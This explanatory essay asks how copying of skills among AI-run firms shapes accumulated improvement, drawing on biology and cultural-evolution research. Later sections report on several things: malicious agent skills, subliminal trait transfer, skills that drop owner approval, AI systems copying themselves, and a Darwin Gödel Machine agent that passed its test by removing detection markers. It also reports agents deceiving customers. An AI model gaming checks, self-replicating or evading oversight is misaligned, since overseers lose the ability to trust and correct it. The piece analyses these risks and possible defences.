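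This process was cumulative, since each change built on a code that earlier changes had improved. It is less clear whether it was selection. If the units that reproduce are organisms, much of the change belongs in the transmission term of Price's equation, and Vetsigian and colleagues call the process non-Darwinian. If the units that spread are codes and genes, those that more organisms can use leave more copies, which is selection on parts. On either reading, the improvement was in a shared set of rules and the genes written in it. The simulation does not show that communal evolution can build a complex organism that differs from its neighbours.

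The genetic code is also an especially favourable case because every organism gains when others use the same one. Firms have similar reasons to agree on a file format, the meaning of "priority 1" or a standard way to report a failed payment. They have much less reason to agree on prices or on which customers to pursue, where a strategy may work because rivals do something else. Heavy sharing could therefore improve the common tools of AI-run firms while making it harder for any one firm to keep an unusual combination of parts.

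There is little sign yet of cumulative selection, even on the shared tools. The VeriSkill experiments improved a skill over many rounds, but one research team chose which revisions to keep. For public skills to improve cumulatively across firms, one firm would have to build on another's improvement, and the combined version would have to spread because it worked better. Studies of public skills have counted copies and edits but have not linked them to how well the skills perform. Seddik found that most copies on GitHub are not updated when the original is edited.

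## How the amount of copying affects accumulated improvement

Suppose 1,000 shops start with the same configuration and improve it by trial and error. Without copying, each shop has to make every discovery itself, but if they all copy the leader every night, they lose whatever the other 999 were working on. Research on viruses, bacteria, groups of people and simple simulated agents gives several reasons to expect an intermediate rate of copying to work best. None of the research described here tested AI-run firms.

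### Combining improvements from different firms

Suppose one shop finds a better refund skill, another finds a better way to set prices, and neither improvement depends on the other. Without transfer, each improvement can spread only as its own shop multiplies. The two lines of shops compete, and if one wins, the other's improvement disappears. With transfer, a shop in either line can copy the other line's improvement and have both. Biologists call this advantage the Fisher-Muller effect, after the geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller.

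Copying can greatly reduce the time it takes for a shop to combine improvements. Suppose each of 100 shops has one of two improvements, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of discovering the other. On average, it takes about ten rounds for the first shop to have both. If one shop in twenty copies the improvement it lacks each round, five shops have both after the first round.

In *Recombination Accelerates Adaptation on a Large-Scale Empirical Fitness Landscape in HIV-1*, Moradigaravand, Kouyos and colleagues (2014) looked for this advantage using real measurements of fitness. They started from a statistical model that uses 1,859 mutations to predict how well HIV multiplies in the laboratory. The model drew on 70,081 virus sequences and explained 54.8% of the variation in fitness. They then simulated evolving populations with and without recombination and compared them after 100 generations.

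Populations with recombination became fitter than those without it, and the advantage kept growing up to the highest recombination rate tested. The advantage was larger in bigger populations, where more improvements compete at once, and when antiviral drugs were present. It was largest at intermediate mutation rates. When mutations are very frequent, a single virus often acquires several improvements by itself, so recombination adds less. Transfer may likewise matter less to firms whose agents can quickly find every improvement on their own.

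These results are more favourable to transfer than Neher and Shraiman's, where populations ended up much less fit once recombination passed a critical rate. The difference may be due to how the genes interact. In the HIV simulations, each further improvement tended to add less than the one before, so breaking up a good combination did little harm. In theory, recombination slows adaptation when a change helps in one combination and harms in another, as instant refunds harmed the shop without a fraud check. Moradigaravand and colleagues could not tell how much the interactions contributed to the advantage, and their model includes only interactions between pairs of mutations.

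### Repairing slow damage

Selection also has to preserve earlier improvements. In a population that never exchanges genes, the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations may by chance all die without offspring. The best that remain have one more harmful mutation, and without recombination their descendants have almost no way to lose it. Biologists call this build-up of slight damage Muller's ratchet because it moves in only one direction.

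The danger is greatest when few individuals belong to the least damaged group. The expected size of that group is

N × e^(−U/s)

Here N is the population size, U is the average number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation, and s is the fraction by which each mutation reduces fitness. Suppose 1,000 shops each pick up an average of 0.05 harmful edits per round, and each edit reduces fitness by 1%. Only about seven shops are then free of harmful edits, and they could all close in a bad year.

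A firm can restore a clean backup only if it notices the damage. If sales vary as much as in the earlier refund example, a shop would need about 800 months of data before a change and another 800 after it to detect a 1% effect.

Takeuchi, Kaneko and Koonin (2013), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller’s Ratchet*, simulated bacteria that take up DNA from dead cells. This transfer could stop the ratchet even though dead cells carry more damage than living ones on average. If a living cell has damage in one of its 100 stretches of DNA and a dead cell has damage in ten, replacing a random stretch with the dead cell's version has a 0.9% chance of repairing damage and a 9.9% chance of adding it. Selection then removes many of the cells that got worse, while the few repaired cells replenish the least damaged group.

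Files from failed firms could be useful in the same way. A bankrupt shop's configuration may be poor overall but still include an undamaged refund skill. A damaged skill can be repaired only while an intact version exists somewhere. In the slower of two simulations without transfer, one particular piece of damage reached every cell a few thousand generations after the least damaged group was lost.

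Takeuchi and colleagues also divided the population into 16 groups, with cells and loose DNA moving between neighbouring groups. When transfer was frequent and the DNA moved quickly, the divided population resisted the ratchet better than an undivided one of the same total size. Partly separate groups can lose different genes and recover intact versions from one another. The model leaves out helpful mutations and interactions between genes, so it shows how transfer can preserve a good design but not how one arises.

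### Newcomers that disappear too soon

A population also needs a supply of new traits, and strong selection can cut that supply. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kaneko (2017), in *Stronger selection can slow down evolution driven by recombination*, simulated a population without mutation that got new genes only from outsiders. The outsiders had adapted to other conditions, so they were less fit than the residents, but they carried some useful genes that the residents lacked.

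Selection first made the residents nearly identical. From then on, improvement depended on outsiders surviving long enough to exchange genes. Stronger selection helped a useful gene spread once a resident had it, but it also eliminated the outsiders sooner. When selection is strong, the rate at which the population gains useful genes is roughly proportional to

s × e^(−ds)

where s is the strength of selection and d is the outsiders' disadvantage. Ueda and colleagues set d at 20. By this formula, useful genes accumulate only about a fifth as fast when s is 0.2 as when it is 0.05. In the simulations, the fastest rate came at about 0.025. A second model, with 64 groups adapting to the same conditions, also had an intermediate optimum, at about 0.06.

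A market that quickly closes unprofitable newcomers could lose useful skills before other firms copy them. Suppose a food business opens an electronics shop that schedules deliveries unusually well but fails within a month. Its rivals may never notice how well it scheduled. The loss is smaller if the shop published its files, because other firms can still copy the skill after it closes, much as bacteria take up DNA from dead cells.

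### Groups that work apart and then meet

Copying can also reduce variety when nobody is eliminated, because people abandon their own approach for a better one. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) studied this with 144 students who played a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients.

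One combination of the starting ingredients unlocked A1, and another unlocked B1, which was equally good. A1 led to A2 and A3, and B1 led to B2 and B3. To go further on either path, a player needed both A3 and B3.

In twelve of the groups, all six players saw one another's results after every attempt. In the other twelve, players worked in pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 attempts. After that, individual players occasionally spent three attempts with another pair before returning to their partner.

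| Ingredients found | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients combined them. Across all groups, players copied a useful new ingredient within two attempts in almost 70% of cases. In the fully connected groups, this copying put everyone on the same path. Those groups were ahead early on, but on average they made their best remedy by attempt 35 and did not improve on it in the second half.

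The game favored partial connection because progress required both paths and players could easily copy a recipe. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups may forget difficult skills. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) included this risk in a simulation of 600 people whose technologies branch like a tree. People sometimes miscopied items, especially complex ones. To improve on an item of complexity C, a person had to know at least Cʳ different items, so a higher r meant innovation required more variety. The researchers compared populations divided into 1, 5, 10 and 60 groups.

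| r | Items needed to improve on one of complexity 5 | Best number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 8 | 5 |
| 1.6 | 13 | 10 |

Sixty groups of ten people were too small to retain complex items. Dividing people into groups also helped less as they visited other groups more often, because the groups became alike.

Firms that copy files exactly should be able to divide into smaller groups than people can, since a group of ten firms can preserve a complex skill as reliably as a group of 600. They may also have more need to divide, because exact copying removes a source of variety. In the simulation, copying errors sometimes moved people onto new paths, which helped undivided populations when innovation required only a little variety.

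### Why studies of networks disagree

David Lazer and Allan Friedman had already found an advantage for slower communication in a 2007 computer model. Each agent copied the best performer it could see, or tried small changes if none was doing better than it was. Groups whose agents saw only their immediate neighbours did better in the long run than groups whose agents could all see one another.

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found the opposite in 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people. Players had 15 rounds to search a desert map for hidden oil. Groups did better when information could reach everyone in few steps, even though the map was designed with features thought to favour slower networks.

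Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. A player with a mediocre spot on the map can try any other spot next and may find more oil there. In the remedy game, nobody can jump straight to B3. A player who has reached A2 would have to go back to worse remedies to start on the other path. Developing an unusual business is probably more like the remedy game, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

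The task cannot be the whole explanation, because Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) got both results on the same task in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. They simulated groups of 100 agents that each looked at a few others and switched only to solutions better than their own. Sparse networks did better when agents copied the best performer, but dense networks did better when agents copied the most common solution, because a new leader's solution spread more slowly and agents kept searching. The same reversal occurred on the kind of map Mason and Watts used. Their players had been especially likely to copy a solution that several of their contacts shared, which fits this explanation.

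Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, offer another explanation. Agents in their model have different skills and can either copy a neighbour's solution or ask the neighbour what to try next on their own. Sparse networks worked better when agents mostly copied, and dense ones when they mostly asked for advice. Copying raised the group's average, but the best solution anyone found was worse than when the agents worked alone. A firm copies when it installs a rival's pricing skill, and asks for advice when it has another firm's agent suggest improvements to its own.

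In *Network Structure Improves Collective Learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on complex statistical problems and adopted only solutions better than their own. In every competition, the groups with slower communication had the best single solution and the better average. AI agents that automatically install whatever scores highest would follow a similar rule.

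### How many sources a firm needs

A practice can die out if learners have too few people to learn it from. Magnus Enquist and colleagues made this argument in a 2010 paper titled *One cultural parent makes no culture*. Let x be the share of people who have a practice, f the chance of learning it from someone who has it, and n the number of people each learner tries to learn from. The share in the next generation is

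x′ = 1 − (1 − f × x)ⁿ

Suppose each learner has n sources, and f is the chance of successfully copying a practice from a source that has it. If f is 0.8 and each learner has one source, a practice that everyone starts with falls to about 11% of learners after ten generations. With two sources it settles at about 94%, because a learner who fails with one may succeed with the other. A practice can last only if n × f is greater than 1, unless people reinvent it or selection favours those who have it. For files, f is close to 1, so a single source is nearly enough. A firm rebuilding a practice from the outside would do better to study several rivals that use it.

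Accuracy matters even more when each generation has to build on the last. Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland argued in 2012 that accurate copying is key to whether culture accumulates. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* explains that without accurate copying, learners have to reinvent much of what others already knew, which takes time and limits how much knowledge can build up. Simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which models how brains and learning evolve together, suggest how accurate copying must be. If learning from others was already widespread, culture accumulated under a wide range of conditions only when copying was more than 85% accurate. Copying had to be nearly 100% accurate if most individuals began by learning alone.

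How accurately learners copy also depends on the information they see. In an experiment from *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, players with full information could easily reproduce other people's items, while those with partial information had to work out the missing steps. A firm that imports a template is like the first group, and a firm that studies a rival's website is like the second.

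### When several sources become one average

Copying from several sources can also reduce variety, depending on how a firm combines them. A shop that takes one firm's refund skill and another's pricing skill keeps both intact. A shop that asks its agent to merge three refund limits of $20, $50 and $110 may get their average, $60. If every new shop averages the limits of two randomly chosen shops, the variance (a measure of how widely the limits differ) halves each round. After ten rounds, less than a thousandth of it remains, leaving almost no differences for selection to act on.

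Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, studied daily "remix parties" on the website Artbreeder, where people use AI image generators to combine and alter one another's pictures. Each party starts from a single image, and the site records which images went into each new one, so the researchers did not have to infer descent. They collected 130,882 images from 368 parties, used half of the parties to train a program that measures how unusual an image is, and analysed the other half in detail.

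Images with more parents were less unusual, as expected from averaging, though the effect shrank by almost half in an alternative analysis. In the main analysis, very different parents produced slightly more unusual offspring, but this effect reversed when the researchers looked only at images with several parents, so they drew no conclusion about recombination.

New images also resembled their parents more closely as remix chains grew longer, and late in a party they drifted towards the site's usual style of portrait. Human taste or the image generators could explain this. Youngblood and colleagues point to a study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI help made individual stories more novel but the collection less diverse.

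People also remixed complex images less often, perhaps because simple ones are easier to modify. Unusual images got more likes but weren't remixed more often. With public skills, people might likewise copy short, general ones more than intricate ones that work better. The Artbreeder study can't show whether copying improved anything, because unusual or complex images aren't necessarily better.

### Where AI-run firms would fall

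Derex and Boyd point out that separation helps only if groups develop new ideas faster than ideas spread between them. In two of their partly connected groups, pairs had started on different paths, but after contact the less successful pairs switched, and the whole group got stuck on one path. AI-run firms could easily get stuck in the same way. If a firm needs three months to make an unusual approach profitable but can copy a more profitable rival in a day, it has to resist copying for the whole three months for the approach to succeed.

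The current spread of public skills looks like partial connection, since most copies aren't updated when the original changes. But these copies add little variety unless people develop them further, and most skills hardly change.

Even firms that work separately may all take the same path. In three of Derex and Boyd's twelve partly connected groups, all three pairs did so, which left nothing to combine. This is the rate expected if each pair had chosen between two paths at random. If three firms run on the same model and it leads each of them to path A with probability 0.9, all three take the same path 73% of the time. Owners who want variety may have to use different models or assign different approaches.

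The best amount of copying also depends on the type of improvement. Firms can safely share a skill that works by itself, such as reading invoices, as soon as one of them improves it. A strategy whose parts depend on one another needs a transfer rate below the critical one, and time to develop before its owner compares it with the market leader's. A roll-up that installs one platform in all its firms is close to a fully connected group, unless its owner deliberately lets some of them differ.

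Firms can also share facts without sharing solutions. In an experiment with 16-person networks, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (*Facts and Figuring*, 2015) found that tightly clustered connections led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. For example, shops could tell one another that a $200 refund limit attracted fraud and still write their own refund policies.

An owner with 120 similar shops could test how much sharing works best. Sixty shops could share every improvement immediately, while the other sixty worked in ten groups of six that exchanged improvements only once a quarter. The test would have to run for several quarters, because early results can mislead. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, the fully connected groups were ahead at the halfway point but not at the end.

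## Traits that spread at the expense of firms or people

Suppose an AI-run shop imports a public skill for writing product descriptions. The descriptions are good, but on every page the skill also adds a line that names it and links to its publisher. The links lead some customers away, so the shop sells a little less. Other shop owners see the line, follow the link and import the skill too. The line can become common even though it harms every shop that has it, because it also advertises the skill to other shops.

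Horizontal transfer lets a trait spread even while the firms that carry it do badly. A trait that passes only from parent to offspring becomes rarer if it makes firms close sooner or leave fewer copies, unless a more useful trait in the same firms makes up for the loss.

### How a costly plasmid persists

Plasmids often slow the growth of the bacteria that carry them, and a dividing cell sometimes fails to pass its plasmid on. Plasmids should therefore die out wherever their genes aren't useful, yet they are common. Biologists call this the plasmid paradox. Using a mathematical model, Stewart and Levin (1977) proposed in *The Population Biology of Bacterial Plasmids* that a plasmid can last without helping its host if it reaches new cells fast enough to make up for its host's slower growth and for the cells that lose it. According to *Mathematical Models of Plasmid Population Dynamics*, a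 follow-up study found that plasmids that slow growth and cannot transfer themselves last only if there are periods when their genes are useful to the cell.

A simplified version of the condition applies to firms while a trait is still rare. Let c be the share by which the trait reduces its carriers' numbers each round compared with other firms, u the share of carriers that discard it, and b the number of new carriers for each one that remains. The trait spreads if

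(1 − c)(1 − u)(1 + b) > 1

If the advertising line costs shops 5% and a tenth of owners remove it each round, b has to exceed 1/(0.95 × 0.9) − 1, or about 17%, for the line to spread. If 100 shops start with the line, about 378 have it after 20 rounds when b is 25%, compared with only four when b is 0, as in purely vertical transmission.

| Cost to carriers per round | Share that discard the trait per round | New carriers needed per 100 carriers |
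|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5 |
| 5% | 10% | 17 |
| 5% | 50% | 111 |
| 50% | 10% | 122 |

A ruinous trait that owners rarely find needs about as much transfer as a mild one that half of them delete.

The rule assumes that nearly every firm the trait reaches does not already have it. Once the trait is common, each carrier finds fewer firms without it, and the spread slows. If every shop ended up with the line, they would all sell less, but none would be at a disadvantage, because no rival would be without it.

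Some biologists doubted that real plasmids transfer fast enough to meet Stewart and Levin's condition. Lopatkin, Meredith and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence and reversal of plasmid-mediated antibiotic resistance*, tested this by mixing equal numbers of *E. coli* with and without a plasmid. Cells without it grew about 2% faster. A version of the plasmid that could not transfer disappeared within two weeks, while a version that could transfer took over the population. The researchers estimated that the plasmid needed a transfer rate of 0.002 per hour to persist and that its actual rate was about 0.01. Eight other plasmids also lasted through tests of 14 to 20 days. Several of them slowed their hosts' growth little or not at all, but one lasted even though cells without it grew about three times as fast.

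Plasmids can also persist through "addiction" systems, which kill any daughter cell that loses the plasmid and so keep u low (Tuffet, Acacia and colleagues, 2026, *Ecological theory sheds light on plasmid diversity and dynamics*). A skill could become similarly hard to remove if a firm's other instructions came to rely on it.

Tuffet and colleagues also simulated competition between a plasmid that protects against antibiotics and one that offers no protection but transfers faster. The protective plasmid won when antibiotics were always present, and the faster one won when they were absent. Both survived when antibiotics came and went at intermediate intervals. Likewise, if shops rarely face fraud, a well-advertised anti-fraud skill could displace one that works better.

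### Malicious skills in public registries

Researchers have found harmful skills in every large collection they have searched, but the proportion varies widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 (0.16%). *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from agent skills, confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills (1.9%). Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, cite an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%) on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw. The studies used different samples and standards of proof, so none of these percentages describes public skills in general.

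Koc and colleagues, most of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation or the chip maker NVIDIA, examined almost all of the registry at the end of May 2026. ClawHub's automated review had classified 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious and another 25,504 as suspicious. A suspicious skill may be harmless, because many warnings reflect how much access a skill has rather than whether it abuses that access.

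Most malicious skills spread by attaching something harmful to a task people want. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 offered an ordinary-looking task but required the user or agent to install a fake component first. Most of these skills came from a few large campaigns, so the 607 are not independent inventions.

An owner who wants to know whether a skill is safe will usually find no other user's opinion of it. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had no stars and no comments in June 2026. Of the skills they could read, 85.06% showed signs of using powerful abilities, such as running commands or connecting to the internet, though many legitimate skills need these abilities.

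These studies count skills, not the firms that installed them, so they don't give a value for b. A malicious skill can also spread without its victims passing it on. Suppose a publisher tricks ten shops into installing one each round, with the same 5% disadvantage and 10% discard rate as before. The number of existing carriers then falls by 14.5% a round, and the total settles at 10/0.145, or about 69. If the registry removes the skill, no new shops install it from there, and the total halves in about four and a half rounds.

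### Traits hidden in training data

A trait can also pass between AI models through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several open models. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the rest. In some cases the student then named the teacher's favourite animal much more often.

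Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. Like merging weights, it therefore seems to work only within a model family.

The effect was also fragile. Before training, one of Nief's student models mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it did so in up to 50.4% of answers if the conversation opened with the same standing instructions as in training, but in no more than 13.1% without them. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights. The effect was strongest at intermediate add-on sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation there.

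Few AI-run firms train models, and copying another firm's skills or instructions would not expose a firm to this effect. Training on a rival's output could, if both firms use the same base model. Reading the data would not protect the firm, since the effect occurred even after the researchers had removed everything except numbers.

### Traits that weaken human control

People have planted harmful traits in components that others want, and models have passed on traits that nobody could see in the training data. Traits that weaken human control might spread between firms in similar ways, but this is conjecture. *MalSkillBench* provides the closest evidence, with two skills that redefine an agent's identity and goals, though people wrote and published both.

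Such a trait could in theory spread without anyone intending harm. For example, a purchasing skill might ask the owner to approve every order over $1,000, and someone might publish a version without that step. Shops using the new version would restock sooner, so other shops would copy it, though their owners might find it harder to stop a bad order. If the change raises the shops' growth by 2%, c is −2%, and the change spreads even without horizontal transfer as long as fewer than about 2% of carriers drop it each round. The advertising line, by contrast, needs horizontal transfer because it harms the firms that carry it.

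No study seems to have followed such a change from one firm to another.

### Searching faster for the wrong thing

Firms decide what to copy by some measure of success, and the measure may be wrong. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a mathematical model to show how a wrong measure affects agents that search for improvements. Each individual chooses action A or B, and in each generation only one of the two pays off. If A pays off 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose A. A lineage whose members all choose A dies out the first time that B pays off. The growth that a lineage loses in an average generation is

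p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

where p is the probability that A pays off and f is the share of the lineage that chooses A.

In Lo and Zhao's simulations, only one individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage with the new best behaviour when p rises from 40% to 60%. Natural selection alone takes about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the lost growth. If individuals can also learn and pass on what they learn, this takes 22 generations. If they also search, by generating a variant of themselves each generation, it takes about six, or four if they generate ten variants and keep the best.

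Suppose the target in the test that picks the best variant is set at 70% instead of the correct 60%. The agents approach 70% at the same long-run rate as they would have approached 60%, and generating more variants gets them there faster. Their test scores keep improving, but their actual growth stays below the best possible.

Selection on real outcomes eventually corrects the population, because the lineage that stayed at 60% grows faster. By the formula, its advantage over a lineage at 70% is about 2.3% per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, the 60% lineage would take roughly 400 generations to make up half the population. If the wrong target were 62%, the advantage would be less than 0.1%, and it would take about 11,000 generations.

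Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which programming agents rewrite their own code and the system tests the results. One agent was supposed to stop reporting tool use that had never happened. It got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect such reports.

Copying by measured profit could have the same effect. Suppose some shops make subscriptions hard to cancel, and this raises their profit for a year before customers start to leave. If other shops copy whichever has the highest monthly profit, faster copying only spreads the mistake to more shops before customers leave. Profit is a better measure than a test score in one respect, because a firm that runs out of money closes. This corrects some mistakes that hurt the firm, though perhaps slowly.

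The correction in Lo and Zhao's model also depends on a lineage that keeps the right behaviour and never copies the others. With an advantage of 2.3% per generation, that lineage would shrink if more than about 2.2% of its members switched to the more common behaviour each generation. Firms that can copy a market leader overnight might easily exceed that rate.

In the model, the best behaviour is the one that makes a firm grow fastest, so even perfect correction would lead firms only to that behaviour. Selection therefore does not tend to remove a practice that helps a firm grow at its customers' expense.

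### The dispute over domestication

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal *PNAS* that AI systems may soon evolve by natural selection. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which humans decide which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems compete and spread without such control. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes their comparison with bacteria that pick up resistance genes from other lineages. An AI system could work out what ability it needs to survive, find code that provides it, and add that code to itself without waiting for a lucky mutation.

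The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports the argument that any imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Developers breed AI for intelligence, which may help it evade control, whereas farmers could breed cattle for milk without making them harder to manage.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that AI reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, but regards today's systems as domesticated because humans choose the tests and discard the systems they dislike. Even the agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine reproduce according to their scores on tests people designed.

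Müller and colleagues had anticipated this argument in their article. They replied that nobody centrally controls the copying of open models and agent templates, where many users and competitors select for different things. Boudry counters that thousands of independent breeders also produced the world's dogs and crops. Boudry thinks that if someone breeds an AI to be addictive or to attack computers, the harm comes from that person's aims and not from blind evolution.

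*PNAS* later published a shorter version of Boudry's argument with a response, *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They say that breeders may miss rare but catastrophic failures because they can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by breaking into other computers, and call for regulation before the danger is certain.

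In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged outward behaviour for thousands of years, and that excessive caution about a technology can do harm too, as with nuclear power. Boudry also rejects comparisons with deception in nature. A moth that fools predators by looking like something else leaves more offspring, but deceiving someone doesn't make a language model spread more widely.

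The evidence on public skills partly supports each side. The known malicious skills fit Boudry's view, since people with ordinary criminal aims seem to have made them. Seddik found that most adoptions on GitHub led to no further ones, so most public skills seem to have a low b. If firms become more tightly integrated, as Woese thought cells did, foreign parts may fit them less well.

Domestication works only on traits the breeder can see. Someone who imports a whole catalogue of skills to get one of them has not selected the others. Boudry finds it reassuring that there are many independent breeders, but this doesn't help if few of them look at what they are copying.

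AI-run firms could also provide the link between deception and reproduction that Boudry finds missing in language models. If a shop's agents earn more by misleading customers, other shops may copy its configuration because it is profitable. Deception then helps the configuration spread, even though the model has no aims of its own. A developer can retrain a model that deceives people, but the instructions that encourage the deception may remain in the shops' files. This is again a conjecture, and it requires only that people copy what seems to work, without any AI system copying itself.

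### How well checks work

A check that rejects a share d of harmful imports reduces b to b(1 − d). If a skill has a b of 50% and the same cost and discard rate as the advertising line, its carriers increase by 28% a round without a check. A check would have to reject about 66% of imports of the skill to stop the spread.

The scanners that Xiong and Zhang tested would not reach that figure. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and judged that 69 needed human review. They looked for any serious concern, not just deliberate attacks. An LLM-based scanner caught an estimated 61% of the skills that needed review, and the two others caught 22% and 25%. Of the skills that no scanner flagged, about 24% needed review. The researchers drew their sample from only 276 skills whose files they could match exactly, so the rates may differ for the registry as a whole.

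False alarms are the other difficulty. The LLM-based scanner flagged about 19% of the skills that the reviewers considered acceptable. If it had the same error rates on 1,000 skills, 20 of them harmful, it would flag about 12 harmful skills and 183 harmless ones, so only one warning in sixteen would be right. Owners who see that many false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

Some false alarms follow a pattern that a better check could recognize. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a scanner raised critical warnings about 11 skills in its research library. Eight of the 11 openly named the access key they needed, and the maintainers had already identified skills that use their own key to call their own service as a common source of false alarms. The paper also cites a large survey in which researchers cleared most flagged skills by comparing them with the repositories they came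 from.

Using several scanners together can cover more kinds of risk. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal, which combines about 70 antivirus programs, flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub had classed as malicious in its review. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged only 7% of those skills but 75% of the ones classed as suspicious. ClawHub had used the scanners' results in its review, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

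Paperclip's previews and switched-off schedules give an owner time to run such checks, but the owner still has to know what to look for.

### Records and recalls

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept much of Müller and colleagues' warning but want to give regulators something to measure. They propose checking whether a system can create new instances, keep changes, vary them, face selection and act on the outside world. Developers of high-impact systems would record the descent of instructions, memories, tools and merged models, sign each version of an agent, and be able to revoke any version.

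A signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe, because a malicious publisher can sign a malicious skill. ClawHub's owners had proposed signing skills but had not started doing so by May 2026. The registry already named an owner for 99.82% of listings, but this had not kept malicious skills out.

Records also remain available only if someone keeps them. While Xiong and Zhang were working, the public repository of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible and the registry stopped showing comments. An investigator trying to trace a bad skill after that would have had to find someone with an old copy.

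Good records are most useful after someone discovers a problem, because they show which firms need to act. A publisher can withdraw a bad version from firms with a live dependency, but copies are harder to reach. Most don't update when the original changes, and a search by hash misses edited ones.

Registries themselves can be slow to remove malicious software. At least eight skills that *Technical Report* confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub when the report was published. Koc and colleagues cite similar experience with older kinds of software, including malicious Python packages that remained available on mirror sites after their discovery.

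Checks and recalls can together stop a skill from spreading even if each is imperfect. For the skill with a b of 50%, a scanner that catches 61% of imports reduces growth from 28% to about 2% a round. If a recall also raises the share of carriers that discard the skill from 10% to 15% a round, the number of carriers falls by about 4% a round. This assumes that publishers don't adapt. Müller and colleagues' argument about imperfect control suggests that publishers may learn to write skills the scanner misses, in which case it will catch less than 61%.

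Recalls also depend on owners wanting to remove the trait. An owner who learns that a skill is sending customers elsewhere will probably delete it, but one whose shop earns more because its subscriptions are hard to cancel has a reason to keep them that way, even with a complete record of where the practice came from. For traits like that, a platform, regulator or other third party would have to require the recall and check that it happened.
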